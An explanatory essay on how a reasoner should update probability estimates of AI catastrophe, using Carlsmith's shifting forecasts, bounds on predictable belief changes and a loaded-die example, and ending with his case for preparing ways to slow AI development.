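Bayes' rule describes someone who has already worked out everything that follows from her beliefs, but real people also learn by thinking. Carlsmith spent much of 2025 writing up the most promising plan he could see for making very advanced AI safe. He concluded that it amounts to getting lucky or getting AI to solve the problem, and thinking it through made him more pessimistic, even without a new experiment. By November he put the chance that AI would destroy humanity's future in double digits. The rule about predictable changes still applies to this kind of learning. If he had expected a closer look to discourage him, he should have been more pessimistic before he took it.

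People disagree about how far an argument should move someone who knows little. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post held that a very weak argument should barely change a forecast, even if it is the best available, because such arguments would exist whatever the truth was. Another replied that someone who starts with only vague opinions can reasonably move a long way on any argument with some connection to reality. The second view is easier to defend for a first estimate, but it is also a reason to expect such estimates to be unstable and not to treat them as carefully considered.

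Very small probability estimates are especially unstable. Carlsmith imagines someone who has to state the probability that the next US president will be a potato. She says one in 10⁵⁰, then changes it to one in 10⁴⁰. By the p/q limit, the chance of such a rise was at most one in ten billion, but she had only picked another tiny number. For the same reason, people shouldn't stay near an old estimate just to look consistent. If a past estimate turns out to be far too low, Carlsmith advises saying "oops" and using the better one.

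His own worry also changes from day to day. On some days he can't see how things could go well, and on others the whole argument seems oddly specific. Regular swings like these are rarely a rational response to evidence. Someone with consistent beliefs who starts at 20% has at most a 2/3 chance of ever reaching 30%, and from there at most a 7/8 chance of ever returning to 20%, so the chance of ten such round trips is below 0.5%.

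Grace suggested a more charitable explanation to Carlsmith, that people can hold only some of the evidence in mind at once. If so, each day's estimate is a noisy reading of a steadier belief. A person could write down her estimate on ten different days, without looking at the earlier ones, and use the average.

### Expecting to be reassured

The same reasoning, applied to the chance that no catastrophe happens, also limits falls. The probability of ever falling from p to a lower level q is at most (1 − p) ÷ (1 − q). Someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe can give at most a 1% chance to ever dropping to 99%. At low estimates, the limits allow a much higher chance of becoming reassured than of becoming alarmed. A person at 20% can, without inconsistency, give up to an 84% chance to one day being at 5%, but at most a 40% chance to ever reaching 50%.

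Carlsmith once heard a worried researcher say that he would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical arguments for comfort. Yudkowsky's essay on expected evidence describes the same mistake in the witch trials, where accusers treated a woman's flight as proof of guilt, but if she stayed, they said the devil had detained her.

Carlsmith thinks people should generally expect to move toward what they now believe is true. A skeptic should therefore expect to grow calmer over the years, unless she is in a case like the waterfall. This holds on average but not always in the short run. In *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, Francetich and Kreps imagine Alice, who thinks there is a 10% chance that a die is loaded to land on five one time in five instead of one in six. If it is loaded, the first roll will still probably not be a five, and her estimate of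 the chance that it is loaded will fall to 9.6%. A five would raise her estimate to 11.8%. Weighted by the loaded die's odds, her average estimate after one roll is slightly above 10%. In the same way, a run of well-behaved models would be some reassurance, but people might see one even if the danger were real.

Carlsmith acknowledged that his new employer, Anthropic, could be an echo chamber and that his salary and shares might affect his judgment. Still, he would not rule out moving closer to his colleagues' views, because he saw no strong enough reason to mistrust his future conclusions. He should be somewhat less worried already if he expects the job to reassure him with good evidence, but should plan to discount the change if he expects it to come from social pressure. He can compare his later views with those he published before joining, but his estimate was only "double-digit," which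 covers everything from 10% to 99%, so it could fall a long way without anyone noticing.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Carlsmith asks a related question of people who oppose slowing AI down because they think the risk is negligible. What would they want if they changed their minds, and what would it take to change them? He argues for "building the brakes", meaning that governments and companies should prepare ways to slow development in case the evidence gets worse. A skeptic who puts the risk at 1% can agree to this without raising her estimate. She may think there is only a 2% chance that she will ever put it at 50%, but by then it may be too late to start building the brakes.
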